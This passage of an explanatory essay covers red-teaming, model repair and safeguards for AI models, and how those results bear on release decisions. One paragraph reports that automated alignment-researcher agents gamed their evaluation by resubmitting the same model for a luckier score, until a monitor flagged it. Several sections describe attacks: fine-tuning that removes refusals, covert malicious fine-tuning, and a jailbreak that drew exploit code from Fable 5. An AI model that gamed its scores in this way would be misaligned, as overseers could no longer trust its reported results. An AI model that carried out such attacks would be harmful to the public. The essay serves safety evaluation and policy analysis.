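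The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. Both sets came from the same two public collections, so the experiment tested the repair on more questions of the kind the agent had worked on. Skye and Eam don't report testing the repair against jailbreaks or measuring how easily someone could remove the refusals again.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tried automated repair on a larger scale. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tuned models to reduce problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one kind of jailbreak. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents more freedom and a stricter test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

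The experiment covered ten kinds of failure in open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

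The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the repair closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that resisted 50% of attacks before the repair and 80% afterwards has closed 60% (0.3/0.5) of the gap to resisting all of them. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which rewards improvement on all of them. Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents didn't know about.

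| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal or its scoring) | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | A different deception benchmark |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents that use tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks and a different judge |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
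| Privacy violations | 57% | A privacy law left out of the other tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset in which users keep pushing back |

For all ten failures, the top method beat the unrepaired model on the held-out test. Some of these tests were more independent than others, since generalising to new games from the same benchmark is much easier than generalising to a new family of jailbreaks. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work against, the result did not generalise, and a developer who repairs a model against a single test should expect the same problem.

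The side effects were probably larger than the formal check suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. Yet instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, and the check could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because several failures share a model. The check in the main experiments also did not count refusals of harmless requests, although the team added this for larger models.

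For a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but this compares the best of more than 150 attempts in each run with the average of six people's single attempts. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents' best deception method was only 20% ahead of the best human one. The people also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150, so the agents would be useful even if their ideas were no better.

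The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. A developer can catch that with a fresh test.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% probably overstates the improvement, because it was measured with Petri, an automated audit that invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit.

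### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

None of these repairs is meant to stop someone who can change the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, a method meant to do so. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works after each attack. They tested its biosecurity safeguards against 26 attacks, which by default ran for 500 steps. TAR did better than earlier safeguards, but its resistance varied when attackers used forms of fine-tuning that change few weights, or learning rates unlike those in the simulation. As with the role-play problem, the defence depends on which attacks were included in training.

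In later, harsher tests, Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score any attack could reach on a Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before an attack, TAR had cut the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, so few people would choose to use the model.

Some defences worked against a weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned version of the defences. These methods may therefore be more useful when a customer's training data happens to contain a few harmful examples than when someone is trying to make a harmful model.

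### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. A developer can therefore try to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text instead of erasing the knowledge later. Because this has to happen before training, it can fix the problem only in future models.

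In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning the subject, and filtering outperformed the post-training safeguards they tested by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

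Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the information. Models trained on filtered data did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's use of the passage, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage could read it without a model. A beginner might still benefit from having a model explain it.

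Studies from 2026 support the basic result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. The models trained with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered one.

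The resistance looks much weaker when measured in dollars than in training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about $50 in computing. They conclude that someone with suitable text and the skill to use it could undo the filter for less than $100. The $100 figure may be too low, since O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant after 10,000 steps, but many attackers could afford even ten times as much. Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

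In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A filtered model with a billion parameters needed about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. Suppression raised this to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

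Both figures are also far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which depends partly on style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can screen conversations without changing the model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that does this in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks every conversation as the model writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, because a coded reply can look harmless without the prompt that set up the code. The system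 then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

The team compared four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
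| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in cost is credible, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The one successful attack on the newest version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,700 hours of testing, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

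A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so chemists and biologists are probably refused more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

None of this protects a model whose weights are public. The classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model, and someone who downloads the weights can choose not to run them. Publishing the probe with the model wouldn't help, because the model can generate answers without it.

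Classifiers can also miss traffic on the developer's own servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting switched off both blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 contractors. Without the logs, Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts to find out what the filters would have caught.

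## How should the results bear on a decision to release?

The same test result can justify one kind of release but not another. Suppose a model resists every prompt but gives detailed weapons advice after an hour of fine-tuning. It may be safe to offer through a website, where users can't change the weights, but anyone who downloaded the weights could fine-tune the model and get the advice.

### What an attacker will be able to do

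Users of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, can only send it inputs, and their requests also pass through classifiers, account checks and monitoring. The most useful test is therefore a prompt-based attack on the whole system by an adaptive attacker. Testing the model without its classifiers is still worthwhile, because classifiers can fail or somebody can switch them off, as with Anthropic's contractors.

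Developers who let customers fine-tune a hosted model also need to test whether the training service accepts harmful data, and how the fine-tuned model behaves with the usual classifiers in place. Checking the training examples one at a time isn't enough, because an attacker can use a dataset in which each example looks harmless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues of this attack, which is called covert malicious fine-tuning.

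The developer of an open-weight model should expect someone to fine-tune it for harm after release, and can't undo that. Prompt-based tests therefore show only how the model behaves when people run it unmodified. Fine-tuning tests matter for a hosted model too, but how much depends on how well the developer protects the weights from theft.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model

Google and Meta had judged earlier open-weight models by how often the models refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

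The assumed adversary was far more capable than two academics spending $2 on ChatGPT. It had machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The team first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model's ability in that area was not close to a worrying level.

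One biology test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A refusal test would not have revealed this. Fine-tuning raised the score partly by removing refusals and partly by adding skill, and an attacker could do both. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

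The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average.

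The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but mostly by small margins. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

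Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers did not claim to determine the overall level of risk, which OpenAI judged separately.

The team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead and makes the release look riskier than it was. Other limits could make it look safer than it was, because a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The team used small training sets and basic tools, and it did not try putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

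The result also doesn't show that newer models are safe. Hossain and colleagues, and a Microsoft team in *GRP-Obliteration*, have since fine-tuned many other open-weight models, but outsiders usually test a model after its release, when its developer can no longer withhold it. For the results to affect the release decision, the developer has to run this kind of test beforehand and repeat it for each substantially stronger model.

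### Open and closed models on the same prompts

Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, compared six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 human-written prompts that cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

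An open-weight model did worst, giving a harmful reply to 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16% (fewer than 296 prompts each), and the two best stayed below 1% (at most 18 each).

All the prompts were single messages, so the test doesn't show how well the closed models would resist an attacker who adapts. The open-weight model might answer nearly all the prompts if someone removed its refusals, so 44% is closer to a measure of how much harmful help it gives before anyone modifies it. The gap between what a determined attacker could get from the open-weight model and from the closed ones may therefore be wider than the test suggests.

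A high success rate doesn't show that the model's help is dangerous. The judge checked whether answers were specific but didn't run the code, and a more capable model could do more damage with fewer successful answers. The results are better evidence about how well these models' safeguards work than about how much harm each model could cause.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

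Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A jailbreak finding had prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), did not mention the exploit code. It described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

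Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

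It isn't clear how much each of these steps influenced the government. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The 99% figure covers only one known technique.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic thought that holding every developer to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. The objection seems right as a general rule, because a developer can hardly promise that no narrow jailbreak exists. But officials with an incomplete report may not have known how narrow this one was, and because the model was hosted,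 they could stop access while they found out, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

### Grading a jailbreak

People may disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate case, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

Some of the confusion arises because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. An attack that gets one of these harmless requests past a classifier has technically beaten a safeguard, but the attacker may have gained nothing useful.

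Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each technique on four axes:

| Axis | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
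| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A technique with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores are. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

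Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects it.

Attack success rates affect the level on this scale only indirectly. A technique that works once in 500 tries scores lower for ease than one that works every time, and a technique that works on many tasks scores higher for breadth. But an attack with a 100% success rate still gets level 0 if it only produces what people can already get elsewhere.

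The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably get level 0 too. Asking what an attacker gains is reasonable, but Anthropic proposed this rule while defending a model that the rule would have cleared. The answer also depends on which tasks the testers try. Other models could match Fable 5 on the examples in Amazon's report, but a technique that unlocks easy tasks may also unlock harder ones that only the stronger model can do. Testers should try a new jailbreak on the hardest relevant tasks before deciding that it adds nothing.

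Scale AI grades whole conversations instead of techniques. Its graders first rate how harmful the request is without seeing the reply, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. These grades are useful for deciding what to repair in a model's behaviour, while Anthropic's scale is better suited to deciding how quickly to respond to a new attack.

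### What companies and the law require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

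OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still applied the existing thresholds in September, when it judged a model called Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

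Red-teaming results were part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers, monitoring and stricter rules for high-risk accounts, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, but the release depended on whether all the safeguards together were good enough.

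Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties.

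The policy also recommends that all developers at that threshold make a strong argument that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could help create new weapons, the argument should also cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic expects to meet the first standard but doesn't guarantee it, and it won't commit to following all its industry recommendations unilaterally. This is a weaker promise than the one in the original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

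The European Union's AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk and requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing. Its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to this class. Developers can choose to follow the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI.

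None of these rules sets a simple pass mark, such as an attack success rate below 1%. That is sensible, because the rate depends heavily on the judge and the number of attempts. But it means that deciding whether a risk is "sufficiently" low or an argument "strong" relies heavily on the decision-maker's own judgement.

### Compared with what?

Both the gpt-oss decision and the severity scale rely on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from a model that is already public, withholding another one achieves little.

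However, each release changes the baseline for the next. For example, the best open-weight model might score 50 on a test of weapons knowledge where experts agree that 80 would be dangerous. If ten developers in turn release models that each score three points higher than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the tenth model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In practice, this means setting a limit in advance that no open-weight release may cross, however little it adds to the previous one.

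A similar problem affects hosted models. A jailbreak of a well-protected model looks less serious on Anthropic's scale when a competitor's safeguards are weaker. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing ordinary security questions protects nobody, because attackers will turn to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for a question about how port scanners work, but much less so for an exploit that only the best models can write.

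### The costs of caution

Most people who ask for help with security are developers, students and defenders. Suppose a service gets a million such requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and only 5% of the rest will stop 950 bad requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, or about 53 legitimate requests for each bad one. That may be a good trade if the answers could help attackers shut down a hospital, but a poor one if the same information is in any textbook.

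Oathout and colleagues write four versions of each topic, each riskier than the last, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Vetted access can reduce the burden that restrictions place on legitimate users, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders, though it leaves out people who have a good reason to use the model but no connection to the developer.

Open-weight models have benefits that a test of harmful capability doesn't measure. Nearly all the independent research on fine-tuning attacks depends on such models. Users can also keep running them on their own machines without depending on one supplier, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight when the company switched it off.

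These benefits are real but hard to compare with a small chance of a very large harm. They are a strong reason to release models that remain well below dangerous levels after serious fine-tuning. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer could get some of the benefits more safely, for instance by giving vetted researchers access to the weights on its own servers.

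### Developers grading their own tests

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, chose most of the tests and made the decision to release it. Anthropic checked whether Amazon's finding mattered and proposed the scale for grading such findings. Both companies had a commercial interest in a particular answer, but they also had the best access to the models, so replacing them completely with outsiders could weaken the tests.

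Outside testers can repeat the most important parts of the testing. SecureBio did some of this for gpt-oss, and CAISI did for Fable 5's safeguards, although the public learned CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, can request a review and must approve the reviewers.

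Outside control has its own problems. The government acted against Fable 5 without publishing its evidence or the standard it applied, so nobody could check its reasoning either. Whoever makes the decision, writing down beforehand what result would stop the release helps, because a company that sets its standard after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that the model passes.

### From finding to action

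A developer could set out such a plan as a table:

| Finding | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak unlocks a narrow task that weaker public models can also do | Release, and repair it on the normal schedule | No reason to delay by itself |
| A jailbreak unlocks many dangerous tasks and gives experts help they can't get elsewhere | Hold back, or limit access to vetted users, until a fresh attacker fails against the repaired system | Don't release, because later repairs won't reach downloaded copies |
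| The model resists prompts, but after fine-tuning it gives dangerous help beyond existing tools | Release only if the weights are secure and customers can't use the training service to do the same | Don't release these weights |
| After serious fine-tuning, the model is no more dangerous than existing open models and stays below a fixed limit | Release, if tests of the whole system agree | Release is defensible; publish the scores so that others can track the total rise |
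| Harmful advice appears only after training on harmful examples | Test the unmodified model on realistic requests | Check whether the same training makes existing open models equally harmful |
| Testers find no failure | Check that the attack works on a model known to be weak, then release gradually | Not enough until serious fine-tuning has also failed |

OpenAI placed gpt-oss in the fourth row. Its evidence for the comparison with other open models was fairly good, but the fixed limit depended on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the High level.

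The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether Amazon's finding belonged in the first row or the second. When a developer can't yet tell which row applies, it should consider the consequences of waiting. Pausing a hosted model for a few days is expensive but reversible, and the developer can often restrict one risky function and leave the rest running. With open weights, the developer can wait only before release, so it should finish investigating any unexplained result first.
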